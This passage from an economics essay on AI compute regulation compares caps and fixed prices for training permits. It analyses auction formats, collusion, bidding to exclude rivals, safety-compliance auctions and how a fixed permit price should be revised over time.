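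The other reply is that harm does jump at some level, but nobody knows which. Suppose the dangerous total is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 105 units, and passing it would do $50bn of damage. Each further unit in that range then has a 1 per cent chance of being the one that passes it, so each adds the same $500m of expected harm, and the regulator faces a flat curve. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements and finds strict limits on training that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. If the dangerous level really could be anywhere in that thousandfold range, it is hard to defend any particular cap as the point where harm starts to rise sharply.

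*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives another reason to expect a blurred curve. Training compute predicts a model's error well, but a little additional training can teach a model to use more compute when it answers, which improves its performance considerably. Models may therefore become dangerous at very different amounts of training compute. The proposed superintelligence agreement partly addresses this with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models, though the proposal describes direct limits on capabilities as preferable.

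Knowing more about the threshold, however, strengthens the case for a cap. If evidence narrowed the dangerous range to between 15 and 25 units, the first 15 units would add no expected harm from this source and each of the next ten would add $5bn, so a cap of 15 would be clearly better than a price. If the possible damage is large enough, the choice between a cap and a price hardly matters. With the original range and possible damage of $50tn, the right price would be $500bn a unit, which nobody would pay, so the fixed price would amount to a ban.

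Several kinds of evidence would help:

- Tests of dangerous abilities on models trained with steadily more compute would show whether success rises gradually or jumps, for example from 5 to 60 per cent in one step. If different families of models jumped at about the same point, b would be large near that point.
- Records of accidents and near misses would show whether the risk per run stays the same as the number of runs grows.
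- Bids in a first permit auction would reveal c, and repeated sales would show how far the regulator's forecasts tend to miss, which is σ.

The proposals vary widely, which suggests that regulators can't yet locate a threshold precisely enough to justify a cap by the slopes alone. A better argument for a cap comes from one of the model's simplifications.

### When benefit and harm rise together

The formula assumes that surprises about benefit are unrelated to surprises about harm. This is doubtful for AI. If a new algorithm gets more capability out of each FLOP, a training run becomes more profitable and probably also more dangerous. At a fixed price, developers would then train more just when each run does more harm than the regulator expected.

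Suppose marginal harm rises by φ dollars for every dollar of unexpected marginal benefit. The extra compute, θ/c, then does φθ more harm per unit than the regulator expected, so the formula becomes

σ²(c − b)/(2c²) − φσ²/c

In the first worked case, the last term is 8φ. The price loses its entire advantage of 2 if φ is 0.25, which means a $40m surprise in benefit comes with a $10m surprise in harm. At φ = 0.5, the cap is better by 2. Whenever φ is above 0.5, a cap is better even if the harm curve is flat.

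Karp and Traeger find a similar effect in climate policy. A lasting improvement in clean technology makes it cheaper to cut emissions now and also lowers future emissions, which reduces the damage from a tonne released today. The benefit of emitting and the harm from it therefore move together. Using plausible figures for carbon dioxide, Karp and Traeger find that a cap can beat a tax even though the harm curve is nearly flat, contrary to what most economists had concluded.

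The value of φ can also be negative, which favours a fixed price. For example, a method that makes models more reliable could increase profits and reduce harm. But a regulator that worries mainly about powerful models should expect φ to be positive, because the abilities that customers pay for, such as writing software without supervision, can also be used to cause harm. This gives the regulator a reason to lean towards a cap even if it doesn't know where the danger starts.

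### Other limits of the model

Straight lines are a good approximation only for small errors. With six developers, the benefit changes in steps rather than along a smooth curve, so a modest error may change nothing or may lead to another training run. The formula is also unreliable when values double, as they did in the example. A regulator can reduce its errors by revising its decision more often. Weitzman notes that if it could adjust instantly and producers responded at once, the choice between the two methods would not matter. Quarterly revisions would help with AI, but they can't undo a run that has already produced a dangerous model.

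The model also counts only total compute. It treats ten runs of 10^26 FLOP the same as one run of 10^27, although the single large run may be much more dangerous. *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation* (Kang, 2026) studies a regulator that knows the average harm per unit but not which users do the most harm per unit. The regulator chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. If heavy users might do more harm per unit than light users, that policy is a ceiling on each user's quantity, with no charge below it. If the regulator knows that heavy users tend to do less harm per unit, it is a uniform tax equal to the average harm.

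The largest developers train the most capable models, but they may also have the best safeguards. If the regulator can't tell which matters more for risk, Kang's result supports a limit on the compute that each developer may use. One company could buy all the permits in an auction, so the law would need to set this limit separately.

Trading can also increase harm without changing the total, as when a careful developer sells its permit to a careless one. Risk multipliers like Christoph's would address this, but perhaps only in part. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed quotas can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated activities are not perfect substitutes, even if the exchange rates between them reflect their expected effects.

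The formula also assumes that everybody obeys the law, and cheating could change which method is better. It compares only a pure cap with a pure price, although Weitzman's 2018 paper notes that a combination of the two can do better than either alone.

### How a fixed-price permit resembles a tax

In the six-developer example, a $360m tax on each covered run would lead to the same runs and the same revenue as the $360m permit, so whatever Weitzman's formula implies about a fixed price also applies to the tax. *Prices versus quantities*, a book chapter on climate policy, distinguishes instruments that hold the price steady from those that hold the quantity steady. By that distinction, a permit sold without a cap is a price instrument like the tax, even though it is called a permit.

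Bornstein and Bedi mention a Pigouvian tax on each company's FLOP as a possible policy. Such a tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, makes polluters pay for the harm they do. The right rate is the marginal harm, which is p in the model. A government that wants revenue might choose a different rate, or tax something else. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) objects to taxing FLOP because they are an unstable measure of the work that AI replaces. If a company halves the computation needed to produce 1,000 tokens, it pays half the FLOP tax on them, though they replace as much human work as before. As algorithms improve, a price per FLOP on training has a similar weakness.

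Permits and taxes still differ legally. A regulator can refuse a permit to a developer with poor security, while a tax office normally just collects the money. An agency may also be able to change the price more easily than a legislature could, but Weitzman warns that an agency with this flexibility may give in to special interests. Stavins (2022), in *The Relative Merits of Carbon Pricing Instruments*, concludes that carbon taxes and permit trading have similar effects when governments design them to be comparable, and that design details often matter more than the choice between them.

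In their survey of redistributive policies, Growiec and colleagues extend the comparison to Plan A's permits for building chips and robots. They treat these permits, with the revenue paid to citizens, as equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income. In both cases, a small group still owns the machines and the public receives part of the income from them. Universal basic capital would give people a share of the ownership, and they expect it to reduce inequality more reliably.

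They see one practical advantage in permits, which is that they are harder to evade than a tax on capital. An owner can move capital abroad or misstate its value to avoid tax, but a company must buy a permit before it builds anything. Evasion is harder still if governments closely monitor the zones where building is allowed. Paying up front also shifts risk to the company. Suppose a data centre is expected to earn $200m over its life. A $100m permit costs as much as a 50 per cent tax on those earnings, but if the project earns nothing, the company has still paid $100m for the permit, whereas it would owe no tax.

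Growiec and colleagues compare how policies distribute income, so their equivalence doesn't extend to how much companies build. If robots and chips became more profitable than expected, companies would build more under a fixed-rate capital tax, but they could not exceed Plan A's cap.

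## Running an auction and predicting who wins

A government that sets a cap still has to decide which developers get the permits. In the original sale of three permits, A, B and C won because a run was worth most to them. This result assumes that each developer wanted only one permit, bid exactly what a run was worth to it, and gained nothing when a rival went without. If any of these assumptions fails, the price and the winners may change.

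### The steps of a sale

The regulator announces the date, the number of permits and the rules, and companies apply to take part. It checks their security and finds out who owns them, because one company might otherwise bid under several names. It also takes a deposit, because otherwise a developer could win at $350m, lose its investors and withdraw without paying anything. A deposit of $50m discourages this, but it also discourages small companies with little cash.

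The regulator accepts no bid below a reserve price. A reserve of $300m makes no difference in the original sale, since D's losing bid already sets a price of $350m. If all six values halved, A could pay up to $450m and B up to $350m, but C's run would be worth only $250m. The regulator would then sell two permits at $300m each and keep the third.

Developers submit bids, and the regulator accepts the highest three. A developer that expects to get away with training without a permit will bid less. The winners then pay, and the regulator enters each permit in a register, which it updates if the holder resells the permit. Payment in instalments helps companies that have spent their money on chips, but the regulator may never collect the remaining instalments from a company that goes bankrupt. If a winner fails to pay, the regulator can keep the deposit and offer the permit to the highest losing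 bidder.

### Three auction formats

In a uniform-price auction where each developer wants one permit, a developer does best by bidding what the permit is worth to it. A winner's own bid doesn't affect what it pays, so A gains nothing by bidding less than $900m and might lose the permit.

In a pay-as-bid auction, each winner pays its own bid. A would make no profit if it bid $900m, so it wants to bid just above the highest losing bid, which means guessing what D will offer. If everyone guesses perfectly, A, B and C each bid slightly more than $350m and the regulator collects about as much as before. But if B expects D to stop at $300m and bids $320m, D can win with $330m, even though a run is worth twice as much to B as to D.

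In an ascending-clock auction, the regulator names a low price, and each developer states how many permits it wants at that price. If the total exceeds the cap, the regulator raises the price and asks again. If the price starts at $60m and rises by $50m a round, F drops out at $110m, E at $210m and D at $360m, so A, B and C pay $360m each. Smaller steps would bring the price closer to $350m. Most designs include an activity rule that forbids developers to ask for more permits than they did in the previous round, so they cannot hide their interest until the end.

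Watching demand fall round by round helps developers judge what a permit is worth, which would be useful in a first sale, but it also helps them cooperate against the seller.

### Why a large buyer understates its demand

Suppose A wants two runs, and the second would be worth $600m to it. The other developers are as before, and the regulator sells three permits at a uniform price. If A bids honestly, the winning bids are A's $900m, B's $700m and A's $600m. C's losing bid of $500m sets the price. A pays $1,000m for runs worth $1,500m, a gain of $500m.

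If A bids for only one permit, C wins the third and D's $350m bid sets the price. A now gains $900m − $350m = $550m, which is more than if it had also bid for its second run, even though that run was worth more than the permit would have cost. C's run is worth $100m less than A's second one, and the government's revenue falls from $1,500m to $1,050m.

More generally, suppose a developer that bids honestly would win k permits at a price p, and the last of them is worth v to it. If giving that one up lowers the price to p′, the developer saves p − p′ on each of the others, so it should give the last one up when

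(k − 1)(p − p′) > v − p

For A, the left side is $150m and the right side is $100m. For a developer that wants only one permit, k = 1 and the left side is zero, so it has no reason to hold back. In practice A would have to estimate the other bids, and if it guessed wrong it could lose a profitable run.

This problem affects nearly every uniform-price auction with large buyers. *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2014) proves that when each bidder values every unit equally up to some limit, a uniform-price auction almost always gives some units to bidders who don't value them most. The paper also cites an experiment with sports cards in which adding bidders reduced the understatement of demand but didn't eliminate it.

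Whether pay-as-bid works better than uniform pricing depends on the bidders. Ausubel and colleagues find that pay-as-bid is better for both revenue and efficiency if the bidders are alike and each values all its units equally. When bidders differ, as AI developers do a great deal, either format can do better. Governments have switched in both directions. The US Treasury moved its securities auctions to uniform pricing in 1998, apparently in part because officials wrongly applied a theorem about selling a single item. Britain's electricity auctions switched from uniform pricing to pay-as-bid in 2000.

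With very few bidders, the price can collapse. Suppose two developers are bidding for two permits, and each would pay $400m per permit for up to two. If both bid their full value for two, the price is $400m and neither makes a profit. If each bids for only one, there is no losing bid to set the price, so it falls to the reserve. With no reserve, each gains $400m. The developers can reach this outcome without discussing it. *Bidding behavior in multi-unit auctions* (2016) explains that uniform-price auctions generally have several equilibria in which bidders reduce their demand for every unit after the first. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that no bidder wants to depart from alone.

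### Laboratory tests of emissions auctions

Economists tested the three formats for the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a cap on power-station emissions in ten north-eastern American states that began auctioning permits in 2008. *Auction Design for Selling CO2 Emission Allowances* (Holt, Shobe and colleagues, 2007) makes recommendations based on that research. RGGI sells its permits by sealed bid at a uniform price, and Resources for the Future's *How should emissions allowance auctions be designed* describes the initial design as largely consistent with the researchers' proposals.

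Burtraw, Goeree and colleagues (2009) give the fullest account of the tests in *Collusion in Auctions for Emission Permits*. They recruited 324 participants at the University of Virginia, who earned about $30 each in an hour and a half. Each participant ran an imaginary firm with five units of capacity. Half the firms, like gas plants, needed one permit to operate each unit, and the other half, like coal plants, needed two. If a unit's output sold for $12 and cost $5 to produce, a permit was worth $7 to a firm that needed one and $3.50 to a firm that needed two.

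In the simplest sessions, 12 people bid for 60 permits, and their costs changed before every auction. The other sessions were more like a real permit market. Six people bid for 30 permits in each of 12 auctions, their costs stayed the same, and they could save permits or trade them between auctions. In half of these sessions, they could also send each other messages before bidding.

| Setting | Average price | Share of possible value achieved |
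|---|---|---|
| 12 bidders, no messages | $3.40 | 97.5% |
| 6 bidders, no messages | $3.03 | 95.9% |
| 6 bidders, with messages | $2.61 | 94.9% |

With 12 bidders, the three formats performed about equally well. With six, prices fell well below the competitive level of slightly over $3.50, and the clock auction did worst. When participants could exchange messages, the average price was $2.83 in pay-as-bid auctions, $2.77 in uniform-price auctions and $2.29 in clock auctions. Of the 72 clock auctions with messages, 38 per cent ended at the reserve price of $2.

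Burtraw and colleagues explain that bidders in a clock auction need to agree only on quantities, while those in a sealed-bid auction must also agree on prices. One participant suggested that everybody start with the quantities at which the previous auction had ended, so that the price would not rise.

The table doesn't show how much of the fall in prices came from having fewer bidders, because the researchers changed several other conditions at the same time. The high efficiency figures also need care, because the six firms could use 45 permits and 30 were on sale, so even a careless allocation would have put many permits to good use. With three indivisible permits and six developers, a single mistake could lower efficiency much more.

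Burtraw and colleagues describe an experiment in which Goeree, Offerman and Sloof sold six units to groups of three bidders who each wanted up to three. If each bidder cuts demand from three to two, total demand equals supply and a clock auction stops. Many groups worked this out without talking. Average revenue was 40 in the clock auctions and 151 in the pay-as-bid auctions. The gap persisted when the researchers gave two of the three bidders strong reasons to shut out the third.

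### Six developers, three permits

Frontier developers may find collusion easier than the students did. In the original sale, D's losing bid sets the price, but D gains nothing by making it. If D stays away, the price falls to E's bid of $200m and the three winners save $450m between them. They could pay D $50m to skip the auction and still be $400m better off. D might even stay away without being paid, if it expects to lose and would have to raise a deposit.

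With a reserve of $300m, D's absence would save the winners only $50m each. The regulator could also keep the list of bidders secret. Under pay-as-bid rules, A, B and C might then keep bidding about $350m because they wouldn't know that D had gone. Monitoring also helps. According to a document from the Maryland Department of the Environment (2008), the RGGI states were investigating ways to detect collusion before their auctions began. But six companies that meet at the same sale every year could take turns without leaving evidence.

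A clock auction therefore looks like a poor choice for compute permits. It would help developers discover the price, but with so few of them, the regulator would probably lose more from developers cooperating with each other than it gained from better information. Sealed bids at a uniform price work well if each developer may buy only one permit, because no developer has a reason to bid less than the permit is worth to it. If developers can buy several, the case for pay-as-bid pricing is stronger.

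### Bids leave out safety and depend on cash

Even without collusion, an auction ranks developers by expected profit. The regulator can learn from a bid how much the company hopes to make if its model succeeds, but very little about what will happen to other people if the model proves dangerous.

Suppose A's run would cause $800m of expected harm to others, B's and C's runs $100m each, and D's run $50m. The net benefit of a run is its permit value minus this harm.

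| Developer | Permit value | Expected harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900m | $800m | $100m |
| B | $700m | $100m | $600m |
| C | $500m | $100m | $400m |
| D | $350m | $50m | $300m |

The auction selects A, B and C, for a total net benefit of $1,100m. Selecting B, C and D would give $1,300m. The regulator could get that result by subtracting expected harm from each bid before ranking them, but this would require a good estimate of the harm, as do Christoph's risk multipliers. The table also leaves out benefits that the developer can't charge for. For example, a model that speeds up research on a neglected disease may produce benefits far larger than its profits.

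Overconfidence raises bids too. Nobody knows what a new model will earn, so the highest bidder is often the one that overestimated its profits most, which economists call the winner's curse. A developer that underestimates its model's danger also has reason to bid high, since it expects to spend less on safeguards and lawsuits.

Finally, a developer can bid only as much money as it can raise. B's run is worth $700m, but if B has spent its cash on chips and lenders will advance only $300m, it loses to D. An established company can pay from its existing profits, while a start-up must persuade investors to pay for a permit it may not win. High auction prices therefore favour companies that are already rich, even when their projects are worse.

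### Buying a permit to shut out a rival

An established developer may also bid for a permit to keep it from a rival. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument about patents in 1982, and it applies directly to permits. Suppose a monopolist earns $10bn from its AI system, and a rival needs the only permit on sale to train a competing system. If the rival gets the permit, each company earns $4bn.

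The rival will pay up to $4bn for the permit. The monopolist will pay up to $6bn, because it loses that much if the rival enters. The monopolist therefore wins, pays the rival's maximum of $4bn and keeps $6bn, instead of the $4bn it would have earned with a competitor. The permit is worth buying even if the monopolist never uses it to train anything.

The monopolist outbids the rival whenever its profit as a monopolist (here $10bn) exceeds the two companies' combined profit after entry (here $8bn). It usually does, because competition lowers prices and moves some of the profit to customers. The permit therefore tends to go to the company with the most to lose from competition. Salop (2021), in *Potential Competition and Antitrust Analysis*, applies the same reasoning to takeovers, and warns that a dominant company's higher bid for a start-up may reflect the value of its market power rather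 than any benefit to consumers.

Salop also notes that the condition can fail if the newcomer has much lower costs or a very different product. For example, if the rival would earn $7bn while the monopolist's profit still fell to $4bn, the rival would outbid the monopolist. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* points out that Gilbert and Newbery's result assumes that research reliably produces the invention. This matters less in a permit auction than in a research race, because the winning bidder is certain to get the permit. If the rival's run has only an even chance of success, the rival's expected profit falls to $2bn and the monopolist's expected loss to $3bn, so the monopolist still wins. The cost of a failed run would lower the rival's bid further.

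Excluding a rival is harder when there are more permits. Suppose that in the original sale, C's new model would cost A $600m in lost sales. C stops bidding at $500m, so A could keep it out by buying a second permit. But that would also raise the price of A's first permit, as happened when A wanted two runs. A would pay $1,000m for two permits instead of $350m for one. It would do better to let C train than to spend another $650m to avoid a $600m loss. The effect that makes a large buyer understate its demand can therefore also protect its rivals, although A would still exclude C if it stood to lose $1bn.

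### Selling weapons that nobody should have

Losing to one rival may hurt a bidder much more than losing to another. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies a sale in which each buyer's loss depends on who wins. Its example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared other countries would get them. Ukraine agreed to dismantle its weapons and received hundreds of millions of dollars in American aid, and Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900m of Ukraine's debts.

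In their model, buyer i gains π_i from the object, and buyer j loses α_ij if i gets it. If the losers' combined losses would exceed the winner's gain in every possible sale, the seller earns most by keeping the object and charging every buyer for not selling it. Each buyer pays up to its largest possible loss, because the seller threatens to give the object to whichever competitor would cause a non-payer the largest loss.

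Suppose three developers want a single permit, which is worth $5bn, $4bn and $3bn to them respectively, and each loses $3bn if another developer gets it. In an ordinary auction, each bids its value plus the $3bn loss it hopes to avoid, so the bids are $8bn, $7bn and $6bn. The winner pays the second-highest bid, $7bn. If the government instead collects $3bn from each developer in return for issuing no permit, it raises $9bn. Issuing no permit also avoids a net loss to the developers, because even if the permit went to the one that values it most, the other two would lose $6bn in total and the winner would gain only $5bn.

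A regulator that charged companies for not helping their competitors would look like a protection racket, and courts might well treat it as one. The scheme works only if the threat is credible and the buyers can't make deals among themselves. Jehiel and colleagues show that with private information the seller may also sell when it shouldn't, because it can only judge the average loss a buyer causes. The more useful lesson for permits is that a high price doesn't prove a run is worth allowing. Here, $3bn of the winner's $8bn bid comes from its fear of losing to a competitor.

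Countries that feared Ukraine's missiles could pay to have them destroyed, but most people who might suffer from an AI accident won't be at the auction. On the other hand, some of the losses that drive bids up benefit the public. When a competitor forces a monopolist to lower its prices, the monopolist's loss is mostly its customers' gain, so a regulator shouldn't count it as harm.

Fear of rivals can also keep developers out of an auction. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996), in *Strategic nonparticipation*, show that some buyers do best by not taking part, even though the sale still affects them. For example, a market leader might have little interest in a permit but be willing to pay a lot to stop a particular start-up from getting one. If the start-up bids, the leader outbids it and uses the permit to train a product that damages the start-up's business. The start-up does better by staying out,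 because then the leader doesn't bid and a harmless third company wins. A regulator who sees few applicants might wrongly conclude that few companies want to train.

### Limits, set-asides and resale

The simplest protection against exclusion is a purchase limit. If each developer may buy one permit, a sale of three guarantees that three different companies can train. The limit also removes the reason to understate demand. In the earlier case, though, it would lose $100m in value, because A's second run would have been worth that much more than C's. It also does nothing when the regulator sells only one permit. Percentage limits don't work well for such small numbers, since a limit of a quarter of the total would stop anyone from buying one of three permits.

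The regulator must also decide who counts as one developer. A large cloud company might own a third of a start-up, supply all its chips and have first claim on its models. Counting the two separately makes the limit easy to evade, but counting them as one may cut off the start-up's only source of money.

With a set-aside, the regulator reserves some permits for newcomers. Suppose it reserves one of the three for D, E and F and sells the other two to A, B and C. A and B win and pay C's bid of $500m each. D wins the reserved permit and pays E's bid of $200m. Revenue rises from $1,050m to $1,200m because A, B and C now compete for only two permits. But D trains instead of C, so the runs are worth $150m less in total. A set-aside may also give a permit to a less careful company, and large developers will look for newcomers they can control.

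A use-it-or-lose-it rule takes back a permit if its holder hasn't begun training by a deadline. This makes it more expensive to buy a permit just to keep a rival out, but perhaps not expensive enough to prevent it. If the monopolist must spend $1.5bn on a pointless run, the most it will bid falls from $6bn to $4.5bn, which still beats the rival's $4bn. The rule could also increase danger, because a company that found a safety problem just before the deadline would have to start training anyway or lose its permit. A government that wants fewer large runs has no reason to force anyone to train, and the rule would stop a charity from buying a permit to leave it unused. A regulator could allow extensions for safety reasons, but hoarders would ask for them too.

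Resale can correct some of the auction's mistakes. When A understated its demand and C won the third permit, A could have offered C $550m for it afterwards, and each would have gained $50m. A developer that can't borrow enough to win can also buy a permit later, once it has raised the money. But easy resale also makes collusion safer. Burtraw and colleagues note that a bidder who bids low and misses out can buy from a winner later.

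Resale doesn't solve the problem of monopoly. *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (Salant, 1982) shows that if companies can transfer their patents, the more efficient inventor always wins the race and nobody buys a patent merely to block a rival. But one company then acquires the other's patent, so the market is still a monopoly. In the permit example, the rival can earn $4bn by training or sell its permit to the monopolist for, say, $5bn. Both companies prefer the sale, and only their customers lose. A competition authority could review every transfer, but this would delay harmless ones.

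Developers would have no reason to buy permits to block rivals if the regulator sold them at a fixed price to everyone who wanted one. With a cap, the regulator has to rely on these imperfect rules. For a sale of three permits, the best starting point seems to be a limit of one per developer combined with a review of resales, because this addresses two problems and doesn't push anyone to train.

### Competing on safety instead of money

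A different kind of auction would make developers compete on how safe their models are. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid whether it wins or loses. The bid is the money a developer spends on making its model comply with safety rules, such as through safety tests and better training data, and the developer can't recover it if a competitor does better.

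Developers submit finished models, and the regulator rejects any that score below a threshold. It pairs the remaining models at random, and the developer of the more compliant model in each pair receives an extra reward, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Both models may go on sale. The reward gives developers a reason to exceed the threshold, since without it they would spend just enough to pass.

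How much a developer spends depends on how much it values the reward. Let p be the cost of reaching the threshold, v the value of the reward to this developer, and F(z) the share of competitors who value it at less than z. If developers who value the reward more also spend more, a developer that spends as much as one with value s wins with probability F(s). It increases its spending until the last dollar raises its expected reward by exactly a dollar. In equilibrium, that gives

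spending = p + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

For example, suppose reaching the threshold costs $200m and developers' values for the reward are spread evenly between zero and $100m. Then F(z) = z/100, and the formula simplifies to 200 + v²/200 in millions of dollars. A developer that values the reward at $80m spends $232m, while one that values it at $20m spends $202m. Average spending is about $217m.

Bornstein and colleagues report that their auction increases compliance by 20 per cent and participation by 15 per cent compared with a plain threshold. These gains come from calculations and simulations with invented values and no real developers. Random pairing can also be unfair, because the two best models may be paired with each other. Bornstein and colleagues suggest repeating the draw or dividing the reward by rank, so that a middle-ranked developer gets half.

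The proposal also depends on the regulator's tests. It assumes that compliance can be measured on a single scale, that spending more always improves the score, and that developers and the regulator test models on the same kind of data. A developer might therefore spend money on raising its test scores, with little effect on how the model behaves elsewhere. Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to standardise than a check that a mask filters 95 per cent of particles, one of the paper's comparisons.

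An all-pay auction of this kind doesn't replace a compute permit. It applies after training, so it can't prevent harm from a model that a company uses internally or that someone steals before release. It also doesn't limit the number of models, because every model that passes may go on sale. Its advantage is that the money goes into safety work, whereas in the six-developer example, A, B and C pay the government $1,050m and have no more reason than before to make their models safe.

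A regulator could auction three permits for cash and later refund part of the money to the winners whose models did best in its tests. If it offered a refund of $100m, a developer confident in its safeguards would bid more, and a careless one would have less to gain. The refund would have to be large compared with profits, because a company that expects to make $900m from a run may not accept a delay of several months for $100m.

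## Selling permits at a fixed price without a limit

Many of the rules that an auction needs, such as purchase limits and reviews of resale, exist because permits are scarce. A regulator that sells a permit to every developer willing to pay a fixed price can do without most of these rules. The number of training runs then depends on demand at that price.

At a price of $150m, five of the six developers buy. The table compares their gains with those in the auction of three permits, where the winners paid $350m each.

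| | Permit value | Gain in the auction | Gain at $150m |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900m | $550m | $750m |
| B | $700m | $350m | $550m |
| C | $500m | $150m | $350m |
| D | $350m | 0 | $200m |
| E | $200m | 0 | $50m |
| F | $80m | 0 | 0 |
| All developers | | $1,050m | $1,900m |
| Government revenue | | $1,050m | $750m |

The developers are $850m better off and the government is $300m worse off. A, B and C pay $600m less in total, which only moves money from the government to the companies. The net gain of $550m comes from D's and E's runs, which would not have taken place under the cap. If the expected harm to other people from those two runs is more than $550m, the auction was the better choice.

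A low price also helps developers that are short of cash. B, which lost the auction when it could borrow only $300m, can afford a permit at $150m. A company planning a run for next spring also knows what the permit will cost, if the regulator has announced the price that far ahead.

### Hoarding, resale and blocked rivals

Nobody will pay another company more for a permit than the regulator charges, so permits have no scarcity value. A company that buys ten at $150m each and uses one has wasted $1,350m. Because the price doesn't depend on demand, developers have no reason to understate theirs, and paying D to stay away would save the others nothing.

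Buying up permits doesn't keep a rival out, because the rival can still buy one. But an established developer could lobby for a higher price. If the price rose from $150m to $360m, A would pay $210m more for its permit, but D and E would drop out. A would support the increase if competition from those two cost it more than $210m.

Small companies lose a possible source of income. Bornstein and Bedi expect young AI companies to earn money by selling allowances they don't need. In a fixed-price sale, a company could charge at most the official price for a permit it had received free and would make no profit on one it had bought.

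All of this assumes that the regulator keeps the price constant. Suppose it announces in November that the price will rise from $150m to $360m in January, and that permits never expire. A speculator can buy ten permits in December and resell them for up to $360m each, a profit of as much as $2.1bn. The regulator can prevent this by making each permit valid only for a named developer and one year. But developers might still start their runs in December to save $210m on each, so a price increase meant to reduce training could briefly increase it.

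### What the regulator gives up

The regulator no longer controls the total number of runs. If ten new companies value a permit at more than $150m, there will be 15 runs that year instead of five. The regulator can raise the price for later buyers, but until it does, it has to sell to every buyer on the same terms.

The regulator also learns less about demand. The price of a limited number of traded permits rises as demand outgrows supply, as Motu Research's *A Guide to the New Zealand Emissions Trading System* (2026) explains for emissions. When every value doubled in the six-developer example, the auction price doubled too, but sales at the fixed price of $150m rose only from five permits to six. A regulator could easily mistake that for a small change in demand. From five sales, it can tell that five developers value a run at more than $150m, but not whether E would have stopped at $200m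 or paid $2bn.

Asking developers to order permits and pay deposits six months ahead would give the regulator some warning of a surge in demand. Asking them how much they would be willing to pay is less useful, because they have a reason to understate the amount if the regulator could use their answers to set the price.

### Setting and revising the price

One method is to charge the expected harm from a run. If the regulator thinks each run has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing $5tn of damage, it sets the price at $250m, and A, B, C and D train. If the true chance is 1 in 5,000, each run does $1bn of expected harm and none is worth allowing. The four runs bring the developers $2,450m before they pay for permits and do $4,000m of expected harm, a net loss of $1,550m. If the true chance is only 1 in 100,000, the right price is $50m, and the higher price stops E and F from training, which would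 have produced a combined net gain of $180m. In this example, underestimating the chance loses much more than overestimating it, and regulators have no record of accidents from which to tell a chance of 1 in 5,000 from 1 in 100,000.

A regulator could instead choose the number of runs it wants and estimate the price that would lead to that number. To get three runs, it would set the price halfway between its estimates of C's and D's values. If its estimates are all 30 per cent too low, it values C's run at $350m and D's at $245m, sets a price of about $300m and sells four permits. If they are 30 per cent too high, it sets a price of about $550m and sells two. After selling four permits at $300m, it would know that the price was too low, but not by how much.

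An automatic rule would avoid a new decision each time, and would protect the regulator from lobbying whenever it needs to raise the price. Let p be the current price, N the number of permits sold, T the target and a the increase for each permit above the target. Then

next price = p × [1 + a(N − T)]

Suppose T is 3 and a is 0.2, so each extra sale adds 20 per cent. The regulator is charging $360m when all six values double.

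| Sale | Price | Permits sold |
|---|---|---|
| First | $360m | 5 |
| Second | $504m | 4 |
| Third | $605m | 4 |
| Fourth | $726m | 3 |

The price reaches the right range at the fourth sale, after four more runs than the regulator wanted. If values double every year and sales are annual, the price falls further behind them each year, because it rises by only 60 per cent even if all six developers buy.

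A faster rule can overshoot. With the original values, a price of $340m and an increase of 50 per cent for each extra sale, four developers buy, so the price rises to $510m and only A and B buy. It then falls by half to $255m, four buy again, and the next increase takes it to about $383m, where three buy. Revising the price every quarter would shorten these delays, but with six buyers, a quarter in which two of them happen to start runs is weak evidence about demand.

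The rule also gives large developers a new way to exclude rivals. Suppose the target is four permits, the price is $300m and each sale above the target raises the next year's price by 20 per cent. A, B, C and D buy one each, so the price should stay the same. If A buys a second permit and leaves it unused, the price rises to $360m and D can't afford to train the following year. This costs A $300m for the spare permit and an extra $60m for its next one, which may be worth paying to keep D out for a year. Counting the runs that developers start, instead of the permits they buy, would make this tactic far more expensive.

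The finance ministry may prefer the price that raises the most revenue. With the original values, that price is just below $500m, at which three developers would pay almost $1,500m in total. It is the right price only if it also matches the harm or the target.

### Why a constant price admits more buyers over time

A price that is right today will probably become too low even if nobody's view of the danger changes. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), published by the American research institute RAND, models this problem. Companies, governments and criminals compare the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once someone has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More of these actors then find it worth acquiring, which widens the gap between the number who want it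 and the number a government is willing to tolerate.

Sytsma discusses measures that raise the cost of acquisition, such as export controls and cloud access rules. A permit price also raises that cost.

Suppose a covered run costs $400m and a permit costs $150m. Only developers that expect to earn more than $550m will train. The paper *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) cites an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. If the run's entire cost falls at that rate, it drops to $200m after 2.1 years and $100m after 4.2 years, and the required earnings fall to $350m and then $250m. A company that expects to earn $300m would not train at the start even if the permit were free, but after about three years it would buy one at the full price.

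To keep out the same developers, the regulator would have to raise the price as fast as costs fall, to $350m after 2.1 years and $450m after 4.2 years. Under a cap, bidding would raise the price without the regulator having to forecast anything.

Competition may reduce what each run earns, so fewer companies may enter than this calculation suggests. This does less to deter someone who wants a model for a cyberattack and doesn't need customers. Sytsma concludes that raising costs has the most effect on those for whom a capability is barely worth having, and that it delays the capability's spread without necessarily containing it permanently. The model is stylised, so it is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its speed.

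If the regulator keeps lowering its compute threshold to allow for better algorithms, the cost of training a model at the threshold falls much faster. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on approving frontier models before release, projected that the cost of training a model as capable as those then at the threshold would fall from over $150m to $1m by 2028. A $150m permit would then go from about half the total cost of such a model, including the permit, to nearly all of it, and the permit price would be almost the only thing keeping developers out.

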